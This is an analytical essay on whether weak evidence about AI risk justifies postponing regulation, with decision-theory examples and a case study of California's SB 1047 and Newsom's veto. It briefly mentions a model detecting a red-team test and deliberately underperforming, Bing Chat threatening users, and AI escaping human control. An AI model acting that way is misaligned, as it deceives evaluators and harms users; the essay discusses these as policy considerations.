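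"Weak evidence" can also mean either mixed evidence or very little evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) imagines someone who has seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. She knows that between one and four of the six faces have a star. Lohn calls one-sixth her "belief" in a star, the support her evidence gives it, and four-sixths its "plausibility", what is left after subtracting the evidence against it. If she had to give a single probability, she might say one-third, which would hide how little she knows. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% may likewise have solid evidence on both sides or almost none on either.

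Waiting for more research can reduce ignorance but not randomness. A person who sees only one face of a die can turn it over and look at the others, but no amount of study would tell her how a fair die will land. Lohn thinks that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, which favours waiting if research can reduce it soon. But he expects the ignorance to last for some time.

The claim that rules are costly is easier to defend. Developers have to pay for compliance, and customers lose whatever products a rule prevents, whether or not the danger was real. Mistaken rules can also be hard to reverse. Once a law is in place, an agency hires staff to enforce it, companies build their procedures around it, and firms that have already paid to comply may prefer that newcomers pay too. Economists advise businesses to be similarly cautious about commitments they cannot undo. According to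 *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms should adopt AI, a company should generally want more than a bare expected profit before making an investment it cannot recover, because by waiting it may learn that the investment is a bad one.

But *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from earlier work by Adner and Levinthal. Waiting preserves a real option only if whoever waits has a credible right to act later, faces limited losses in the meantime, and will have a meaningful decision to make then. A legislature may not meet these conditions. A bill that could pass this year may fail next year because its opponents have won seats or the industry has more money to spend against it.

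Companies can also make releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning about a technology by scaling it up from learning by letting time pass. A society that scales up first may discover a danger too late to withdraw the technology, but waiting means going without the benefits in the meantime. When people propose to "wait and see" before regulating AI, companies usually keep releasing models, so society is learning by scaling up.

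### Marginal risk

Some advocates of waiting want evidence of AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds relative to existing computer systems. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand these risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as one of several people calling for a high standard of evidence.

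The idea behind this is sound. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only what he could find in a library, restricting the chatbot will not prevent any poisonings. Safety engineers use a similar comparison when deciding whether to release a system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "comparative argument", in which a developer shows that a system behaves no worse than a comparator on defined safety measures.

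A model's marginal risk depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose that each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points. A company that compares each model with the previous one will report a small marginal risk ten times, although the tenth model leaves the attacker's chance twenty points higher than it would be without AI. A regulator deciding on one more release may want the two-point figure, because the attacker already has the earlier models, but a legislature deciding on a rule for the whole industry should care more about the twenty-point figure.

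The comparison may not be possible for the most advanced AI. Casper and colleagues point out that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be speculative to some degree, so a government that waits until it understands this risk could wait indefinitely. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that it is hard to say what AI development "without safety measures" would look like, because AI companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a product. The reader contrasted this with climate science, where researchers can estimate what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions.

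### How much proof is enough

People who agree about the evidence may still disagree about whether it is strong enough to act on. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) gives a classic explanation. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

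Suppose a rule costs $1.5 billion a year and prevents $4 billion of harm a year if a danger is real, but nothing if it is not. In a single year, the rule is worth having if the probability of the danger is above 1.5/4, or 37.5%. If the rule would prevent $150 billion of harm, the threshold would be 1%. Someone who demands "strong evidence" therefore hasn't set a standard until they say what it would cost to adopt an unnecessary rule and what it would cost to go without a necessary one.

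Some philosophers wanted scientists to leave this weighing to officials. A scientist would report that a danger has, say, a 20% probability, and officials would decide whether that is enough to act on. Rudner answered that the scientist must still decide whether the evidence for the 20% figure is strong enough to report it.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists also make such decisions long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, which are toxic pollutants. Pathologists have evaluated the same slides of rat livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the 1990 evaluation, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists could not all agree, so they classified the growths by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its regulation of dioxins.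 If a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, the government is more likely to regulate too little, and if he or she calls them all cancerous, it is more likely to regulate too much. Officials who see only the final count cannot correct for these choices.

People who test AI make comparable choices when they decide what counts as a harmful answer, how hard to try to get one, and what to conclude if they find none. Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's mind in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security firm's research lab. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer either once in 100 prompts or once in 200, and that testers try 520 prompts without seeing any harm. The odds that the model has the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. But if the possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the odds fall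 by only 23%.

A legislator who initially thought these two low failure rates equally likely would, after a clean test, still give the higher one a probability of about 44%. If that rate would make the $1.5 billion rule worth $4 billion, she should still adopt it. A clean test is therefore weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones. Kaur's calculation also assumes that the prompts are roughly independent trials, which would be false if the model detected the test and performed below its ability in response.

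### A two-year example

The threshold of 37.5% doesn't account for the possibility of learning more. Suppose the legislature plans for two years instead of one, and thinks the danger is as likely to be real as not. The rule then has an expected benefit of $2 billion a year and a cost of $1.5 billion. The table shows what four policies are worth on average, compared with having no rule.

| Policy | First year ($bn) | Second year ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
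|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule and keep it for both years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, and adopt the rule only if the danger is real | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Adopt the rule, learn the truth, and repeal the rule if it is useless | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt the rule | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The figure of $1.25 billion is a one-half chance multiplied by a gain of $2.5 billion, which is the $4 billion of harm prevented minus the cost of the rule.

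Waiting to learn is better than adopting a permanent rule, even though the rule is worth having on present evidence. This is the strongest form of the argument for delay because it does not require dismissing the danger. But it works only if the legislature cannot undo the rule and will learn the truth without adopting it. If the legislature can repeal a useless rule, it does better to adopt the rule at once, gaining the $0.5 billion the rule is expected to be worth in its first year. If it learns nothing by waiting, it gives up a year of protection for no benefit.

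Adopting now can be the best choice even if repeal is uncertain. If there is a one-in-three chance that the legislature would repeal a useless rule, adopting now and waiting to learn are both worth 1.25. If the chance is any higher, adopting now is best. Someone who opposes a rule mainly because they think governments never repeal anything should therefore be interested in a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it.

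The answer changes for a more expensive rule. If the rule costs $2.2 billion a year, the legislature expects adopting it to lose $0.2 billion in the first year. When the evidence will arrive anyway, waiting is worth $0.9 billion and adopting first is worth $0.7 billion. If only the rule will produce the evidence, adopting first is still worth $0.7 billion, but waiting is worth nothing because the legislature never gets a reason to adopt.

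Lasting harm also weakens the case for waiting. In the example of the $1.5 billion rule, suppose that a real danger left alone for the first year does another $1 billion of damage in the second year that no later rule can prevent. The permanent rule is then worth $1.5 billion, compared with $1.25 billion for waiting to learn.

Narayanan and Kapoor might object that nobody can justify a probability of one-half. A legislator can respond by trying a range of probabilities. If the evidence will arrive either way, waiting is best when the probability of the danger is below 37.5%, and even a permanent rule is better than waiting when it is above about 55%. Between those figures, the choice depends on whether she can count on repeal. She may find it easier to say which range the probability falls in than to defend an exact number.

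Economists have found similar patterns in more detailed models. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes climate policy exercises in which waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. AI changes much faster than the climate, which favours acting early, although researchers may also learn about it faster.

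*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) simulates the pacing of AI development, including how much computing power goes to safety research. Across ten versions of the safety technology, rules that moved computing power into safety research early reduced the simulated risk most consistently. Delays late in development helped in some versions, for example when safety research became more productive as AI became more capable. Setting a minimum level of computing power for safety research reduced the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the version. Because this range is so wide, the simulation is more useful for showing that researchers need to measure how well safety research works than for predicting what any rule would achieve.

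### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that enough good evidence won't arrive by itself. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses of a model, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now, because these would produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

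They also think the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the incident. Researchers tend to study what they can measure easily, so they may miss slow or subtle effects on society. Many of them also take money from AI companies. A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

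These examples mostly concern harms that researchers might miss, but evidence can also be biased towards overstating harm. A laboratory demonstration of an AI system behaving alarmingly attracts attention, while a researcher who finds nothing may not publish. Better reporting would help to correct bias in either direction.

Companies can be better off without evidence of danger, which is the best reason to doubt that it will arrive without a rule. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, since an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone sue. A company that follows this advice will not create the records that a legislature is waiting for, but a law that requires those records removes the advantage of not keeping them.

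Suppose, in the two-year example, that a reporting rule costs $0.1 billion, prevents no harm, and reveals after a year whether the danger is real. If the legislature would otherwise learn nothing, starting with the reporting rule is worth $1.15 billion, compared with $1.0 billion for adopting the main rule permanently and $0.5 billion for waiting without learning anything. If the reports have only an 80% chance of settling the question, the value falls to $1.0 billion, no better than the permanent rule. And if the evidence would have arrived anyway, the legislature has wasted $0.1 billion.

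Casper and colleagues may concede too much about substantive rules. If the legislature can easily repeal the main rule, adopting it together with the reporting rule is worth 1.65. Weak evidence is not always a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is one when the rule is hard to undo or costs more than it is expected to save.

One objection to the proposal is that fifteen new requirements would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that process rules are usually much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take some of the most demanding steps. But if the companies already do the work, a rule produces new information only by making them share it, and if they do not, compliance may be expensive. A reporting requirement that costs every company the same amount also burdens small companies most, which can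 protect large ones from competition.

Casper and colleagues would limit this problem with thresholds that restrict rules to models that are expensive or use a lot of computing power. They consider unnecessary paperwork for some companies a negligible harm. That seems right for registration, but an outside risk assessment costs more than filling in a form. By their count, the European Union had fully enacted nine of the fifteen measures by February 2025, so researchers should be able to measure some of the costs.

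Another worry is that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues say that if this happens, it will be because the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. Hiscott adds that any major overreach would require lawmakers to pass separate substantive rules. But process rules can do damage without any new law. An agency may keep collecting reports long after they stop being useful, and if it can demand more tests before each release, it can delay a product indefinitely. The measures on the list mostly require documentation and do not give an agency this power, but a legislature could add it. A sunset clause would help end reporting that is no longer useful.

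Companies could also comply by reporting many uninformative tests. Kaur shows why the number of prompts is a poor guide to a test's quality. If a procedure draws harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a single run that finds nothing is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark when the harm is as rare as one in 1,000. A procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and dangerous models provides no evidence, however often testers repeat it. Under a useful reporting rule, companies would therefore report how well their tests separate dangerous models from safe ones.

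Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, but the two groups disagree less than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, and the two-year example supports a higher standard for policies that are hard to reverse. Bommasani's group also calls for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but does not say what part regulators should play. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether governments should make companies produce the evidence.

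### Precaution and unequal damage

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting before the evidence is complete. Governments adopted a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Even a strict cost-benefit analyst could accept this modest version. Stronger versions would prohibit an activity until its promoters show that it is safe. Critics object that prohibition has dangers of its own. For example, if a rule delays an AI system that would have improved medical diagnosis, some patients may die, and nobody can prove in advance that this will not happen.

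Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Commenting on their essay, Aryeh Englander asked whether such policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A cheap reporting rule might pass both tests, but a ban on developing more capable models would do more harm than good if the risk is negligible, and doing nothing would not help if the risk is high.

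Uncertainty can also raise expected harm directly, if damage grows faster than the severity of the problem. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues made this argument about climate change in 2014. Suppose a problem of severity *x* does *x*² billion dollars of damage a year. If the severity is certain to be 1, the damage is $1 billion, and a rule that prevents it for $1.5 billion is not worth having. If the severity is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average severity is still 1, but the damage is either nothing or $4 billion. The average damage is then $2 billion, so the same rule is worth having. In general, the expected value of *x*² equals the square of the average severity plus the variance, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, so a wider spread around the same average means more expected damage.

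This result depends on how damage increases with severity. If damage rises in proportion to severity, an equal chance of severity 0 or 2 does the same damage on average as a severity of 1. If damage cannot go above $1 billion, the wider spread cuts the average to $0.5 billion. The result also requires average severity to stay the same as the spread widens. New research may widen the range of outcomes while showing that the problem is milder on average.

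Squared damages also make no difference when the doubt is about the probability of a single catastrophe of fixed size. If one expert puts the probability at 1% and another at 19%, a legislator who trusts them equally should expect the same loss as if both had said 10%. Much of the debate about extinction from AI is about a probability of this kind, so the experts' disagreement does not by itself raise the expected loss. The argument from squared damages works better for harms that vary in size, such as cyberattacks, where an attack twice as large may do more than twice the damage because it overwhelms the people who make repairs.

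Even where the argument works, it does not settle when to act. The same spread of outcomes that raises expected damage also raises the value of learning which outcome will occur. The legislature still has to ask whether it can repeal the rule and whether it will learn anything by waiting.

### How a lobby can mislead with true results

A government that waits for evidence also needs that evidence to be presented fairly. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled how a lobby can prevent this without lying. They based the model on tobacco companies' practice of finding and circulating independent studies that suited them.

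The scientists in the model compare a familiar option, which succeeds half the time, with a new one, which succeeds slightly more often, but they do not know that the new one is better. In each round, the scientists who favour the new option test it several times and share the results with their contacts. Policymakers run no tests. They begin skeptical of the new option, hear from some of the scientists, and revise their opinions by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A propagandist sees all the results, which are real and come from honest scientists, and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new option look worse.

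The same mathematics applies to a product whose harmful effect appears in 55% of trials, against a baseline of 50%. Chance alone will make some honest studies of it misleading. In about 26% of studies with 10 trials, the effect will appear four times or fewer, which makes the product look safe. With 100 trials, it will appear 49 times or fewer in about 13% of studies. With 1,000 trials, fewer than one study in a thousand will mislead.

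Suppose that twenty scientists each run a 10-trial study of a product, and that a legislator thinks the true rate of a harmful effect is equally likely to be 55%, which would make the product harmful, or 45%, which would not. If she sees all twenty studies and they find the effect in 110 of 200 trials, the expected number if the rate is 55%, she should be about 98% sure that the product is harmful. By chance, about five of the studies will find the effect in fewer than half of their trials. If a lobbyist sends her only five such studies, each with four positive trials out of ten, and she mistakes them for a fair sample, she will be only about 12% sure, even though her arithmetic is correct.

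In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. The policymakers did better when they heard from more scientists, when the effect was larger and when the studies were bigger. Adding scientists to the field often made matters worse if the policymakers still heard from the same number, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues checked whether the policymakers went wrong only because they counted some studies twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. Without double counting, the propagandist was less effective but the pattern was similar.

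In one variation of the model, the propagandist paid for new research and published only the results he liked. He did best by dividing his money among the smallest possible studies. With enough money for 1,000 observations, he could run 1,000 studies of one observation each and publish only the misleading ones. But it was often cheaper and less risky to circulate other people's work. In a second variation, a journalist with no wish to mislead reported one study from each side in every round. The policymakers still moved toward the truth, but much more slowly than when they saw all the evidence.

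The model also suggests that delay can help a lobby. On average, each round multiplies a policymaker's confidence in the truth by two factors, one above 1 for the scientists she hears from and one below 1 for the propagandist. If their product is below 1, she moves further from the truth the longer the debate goes on. In the two-year example, a one-in-five chance that a lobby will convince the legislature that a real danger is absent reduces the value of waiting to learn from 1.25 to 1.0, which is no better than adopting a permanent rule.

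Weatherall and colleagues leave much of politics out of their model. Their policymakers never suspect that the propagandist is selecting results, whereas a real legislator can discount a lobbyist's mailing or ask for a review of all the studies. The model has no rival lobby, and nobody in it has an ideology or an election to win. Weatherall and colleagues also set aside the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer.

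Most importantly, the model assumes the propagandist is wrong. If the true rate were 45%, a campaign group could mislead legislators just as easily by circulating only the 26% of 10-trial studies that found the effect six or more times. The model gives reason to distrust selected evidence from anyone, but no reason to think industry is wrong about a particular risk.

It also fits some questions about AI better than others. Researchers can repeatedly test whether a chatbot helps novices with a laboratory task, and a few small studies will give misleading answers by chance. But they cannot run repeated trials of whether a future system will escape human control. On that question, a lobbyist would select experts and arguments instead of trial results, and larger studies would not prevent this.

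## California's SB 1047: a doubt followed from research papers to a veto

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Many opponents had argued that scientists had little evidence of the dangers the bill addressed. One opponent, a member of Congress, cited a research paper to support this argument. Her letter and those of other participants are public, so readers can compare what the researchers wrote with how politicians, trade associations and an investor used the same doubt.

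### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, summarised it in an August letter, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and expensively modified versions of them. The bill required developers to test these models for the capability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps to reduce any danger they found, and be able to shut a model down, but only while it was in their possession. It aimed to prevent what it called "critical harms". *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) gives cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples.

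Most of these duties were process rules, and the bill contained others, including whistleblower protection and, after amendments in August, public reporting. But the bill also made a substantive rule that developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the state sue a developer whose model caused such harm. This worried companies that publish their models' weights, because they cannot supervise or withdraw a model once other people have copies. The bill gave them some relief. Sunny Gandhi, who worked for Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that if another company spent more than $10 million modifying an open model, that company became responsible for its safety.

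### What the researchers found

The central paper in this story is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024). Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models that other people adapt to their own uses, and anyone can download the weights of the open ones. The researchers wanted to know the marginal risk of open models, meaning how much risk of misuse they add compared with closed models or older technology such as web search.

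"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" listed six steps for a complete analysis of misuse risk: identifying the threat, describing the risk that would exist without open models, describing the defences that would exist without them, giving evidence of added risk, assessing how easily people could defend against that added risk, and stating the assumptions made. The paper checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. It concluded that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models.

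They qualified this conclusion, writing that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed but does not show by itself that open models increase the risk. They also assessed two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the current marginal risk to be low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, but considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Open models let people without technical skill produce such images of a particular person. They did not consider scenarios in which AI takes over, and said their method could not account for risks nobody had thought of. They also expected the risks to change as models and defences improved.

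Kapoor and colleagues reported mainly that nobody had done the research, which is compatible with a large danger or a small one. But readers could fairly easily take away something more reassuring, because the introduction also called the current evidence for marginal risk "weak for several misuse vectors", and weak evidence sounds more like a result than missing research does. The paper advised governments to fund studies first, and to consider further measures once the uncertainty had shrunk and if the risks proved significant. A politician who cited it as a reason for patience was drawing on advice it did give.

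Other researchers soon shortened the conclusion. In May, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, summarised the paper as one that in many cases "finds current evidence lacking". This summary is broadly accurate, but it leaves out the paper's finding about faked images. Nothing suggests that anyone in Congress relied on it, but it shows that a technical doubt can lose its details among specialists who are not trying to defeat a bill.

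### "Little scientific evidence of harm"

On August 7, Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener to oppose his bill. She argued that it concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" from advanced models in the form of mass casualties or dangerous weapons. Her footnote for that sentence cites only Kapoor and colleagues.

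The footnote proves that she or her staff drew on the paper, but her sentence differs from it in three ways. She wrote about "advanced models", which include the closed models that companies such as OpenAI sell, although the researchers had studied open ones. She addressed whether harm had occurred, rather than how much risk open models add to what already exists. She also said there was little evidence, when the researchers had said that there was not enough research to tell. Her sentence is true, since nobody had documented mass casualties caused by AI, but a reader would probably assume that scientists had looked for such a danger and found little sign of it.

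She also left out the researchers' expectation that the risk would change with more capable models. This omission mattered a great deal because SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models, one of their main examples of open models, would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Research on models of that size gives limited information about whether models costing at least sixteen times as much would be safe or dangerous.

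Later in the three-page letter, Lofgren allowed that the risks of open models might justify requiring the ability to shut models down, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise". She cited a report in which a federal agency advised against restricting open models "at this time" and recommended monitoring them. Her claim went further than the report, because recommending monitoring is not the same as finding a precaution unjustified. She ended by objecting that much of the bill imposed requirements "without a sound evidentiary basis". She treated a finding that a risk had not been properly studied as a reason to reject a law about it, and asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

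Lofgren had other arguments, some better than this one, and two of them did not depend on the danger being small. The bill relied on tests of dangerous capabilities, but she pointed out that developers had no standard tests for confirming that a model could cause critical harm. A company might therefore test in good faith and still not know whether it had complied. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open models, on which smaller companies depend.

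On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom and asked him to veto the bill if it passed. They said it would create unnecessary risks for the state's economy with "very little public safety benefit", according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The letter also repeated the sentence about little scientific evidence that Lofgren had sent to Wiener, as quoted by Casper and colleagues, who criticise the letter.

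Four days later Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight signatories, wrote to the speaker of the California State Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They described "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law "at this time", which restored a qualification about timing that the earlier sentence lacked. They based the claim on immature testing methods and disagreements among AI safety researchers, and did not cite Kapoor and colleagues. In a footnote, they wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities in language models. The paper they cited, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, is about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and a model could still acquire a dangerous ability gradually.

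Lofgren and Eshoo doubted the evidence for the bill's substantive core, but they also credited Wiener with "great improvements". They said the new public reporting requirement would make frontier models and "their true risks" more transparent, and they supported protecting whistleblowers.

### How the claim travelled among the bill's opponents

Several industry groups cited the members of Congress in their own letters to Newsom. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a letter from eight organisations including NetChoice and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, cites the August 15 letter in its first footnote. Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), also cited that letter with a link, but for its warnings about startups and scientific development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites Lofgren's first letter, the one to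 Wiener.

Some of the parties who wrote to the governor were citing each other, so a governor who read all this mail could have got the wrong impression that many independent parties had reached the same view. These footnotes show only that industry groups used the letters from Congress, not where the members got their arguments. There are two accounts of that, and both could be true. Gandhi complained that the members had echoed the talking points of companies that resist regulation, "intentional or unintentional". Lofgren and Eshoo said they had relied heavily on the committee's own scientists, engineers and lawyers, who regularly consult academics and industry.

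Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that had signed the coalition letter, expressed the doubt in its simplest form. In the group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, its policy director says the legislature is passing laws "based on science fiction fantasies" and compares the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. A reader could not tell from these remarks that anyone had tried to measure the risk, or what evidence might change the director's mind.

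### How supporters handled the uncertainty

Wiener answered Lofgren within four days. He said the bill addressed dangers to public safety, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid, and not existential risk. He called these dangers "well-documented" and cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had named weapons of mass destruction as a possible threat from their models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, also recommended that developers test for such capabilities.

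These are good reasons to test a model, but Wiener called them "substantial evidence" when they are mostly expert expectations. He did not challenge Lofgren's use of the research paper or discuss marginal risk. A reader of only the two letters would not know that the paper contained too little about the bill's subject to settle the dispute.

Wiener had a better answer to the objection that safety tests were immature. He said the bill suited an early stage of the technology because its requirements referred to standards and best practices that would develop over time. NIST had published draft guidance in July. He argued that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. He added that the largest developers had already promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, to carry out such tests. Under his bill, a developer whose tests found no dangerous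 capability would have had little danger to reduce, so the required tests would have supplied some of the evidence that Lofgren said was missing.

This does not fully answer her, because a company that passes an unreliable test may still be sued later, and one that fails it may spend money on a danger that does not exist. The disagreement is over whether the state should require the best available tests or wait for better ones, and how much liability should depend on today's tests in the meantime.

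Gandhi used uncertainty more directly as a reason to act. He argued that developers should have to take reasonable care because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. He also rejected waiting for "perfect information about risk", though none of the letters from Congress had asked for that. And he claimed that AI systems had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons", without explaining whether the assistance went beyond what a search engine offers. Kapoor and colleagues had found that question mostly unanswered, a qualification that supporters and opponents both left out.

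In a letter to Newsom, the family advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2024) argued instead from experience with other technologies. It said parents had been "caught off-guard" by social media and had to clean up afterwards. This argument needs no estimate of AI risk, but its weakness is that people remember technologies that turned out badly more readily than those that didn't.

### What Newsom wrote

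Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Mozilla and the eight House Democrats among those who had urged a veto. The reasons he gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) overlap with theirs less than one might expect.

Newsom objected first to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a model in a risky setting or for critical decisions, and would impose strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. Neither objection depends on the danger being small. Together they imply that the bill covered both too little and too much, which is consistent if one thinks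 the law should regulate AI by how people use it instead of how much it cost to build.

Newsom also rejected the strongest forms of the argument for waiting. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. He disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve, and said California might well have to act alone if Congress did not act.

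Near the end of his veto message, Newsom wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that he would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define this analysis, which could mean anything from a forecast of AI progress to a record of past test results. Nor did he say what result would justify a law like SB 1047. His own warning about small models was a forecast, and he gave no evidence for it, although it may well have been correct.

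The veto message has no footnotes and mentions neither Lofgren nor Kapoor and colleagues. It does not use the term "marginal risk" or discuss open models. But it shares eight consecutive words with Lofgren's first letter, "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren used them to describe the regulation she would support, and Newsom used them to describe the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body. His staff could plausibly have taken the phrase from her or from another letter that repeated it, but shared wording is much weaker evidence of borrowing than a footnote, and it does not show that her argument changed his mind. Lofgren welcomed the veto. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024) quotes her as saying that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical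 data".

Critics of the veto have also shortened Newsom's veto message. Casper and colleagues group it with Lofgren's letter as an argument that nobody had yet observed the risks. They join Newsom's words about empirical evidence to a later phrase about practices "rooted in science and fact" by inserting "we need". In the original, the later phrase describes work that experts were already doing. Casper and colleagues also leave out his statement about not waiting for a catastrophe. They warn readers against judging people by quotations out of context, and that warning applies to their quotation of Newsom.

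### Two articles that asked for evidence

Five days before the veto, seventeen AI researchers, seven of whom had also worked on the February paper, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They cited SB 1047 as an example of a debate in which experts disagreed about the evidence. They also proposed that highly committal policies meet the "high evidentiary standard" that Casper and colleagues later criticised.

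The article kept much of what the letters from Congress had dropped. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that today's models might not have devastating consequences, but that "significantly more powerful and risky" ones were likely in the near future. They wanted early-warning systems "as soon as possible" and more transparency about advanced models. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible discoveries, such as a model with a particular dangerous capability, to government responses. People who disagree about whether a discovery will happen could still agree on what to do if it does. The blueprint would also set out in advance what evidence is enough to trigger a response.

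They also noted that "no solid evidence" supported existing thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Newsom's complaint about thresholds resembles this, but many people had criticised them, and neither text cites the other.

Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz published *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) in December, too late to influence the veto, although Casado himself may have influenced it. At a conference that month, he said that an investor like him should have a voice in the debate but not drive it, and that on SB 1047 "I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). His main objection there was to making developers liable, which he said was "maybe" worth doing for AI but would break with decades of software policy.

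The essay is less tentative, and it changes the meaning of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues had used the term for any risk that a technology adds to what already exists. Casado defines it as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental shift in policy. Under his definition, a technology could multiply an old harm and still have no marginal risk. For example, people made faked sexual images with Photoshop long before AI, so the images are arguably not a new class of risk, yet Kapoor and colleagues found that open models had made the problem considerably worse.

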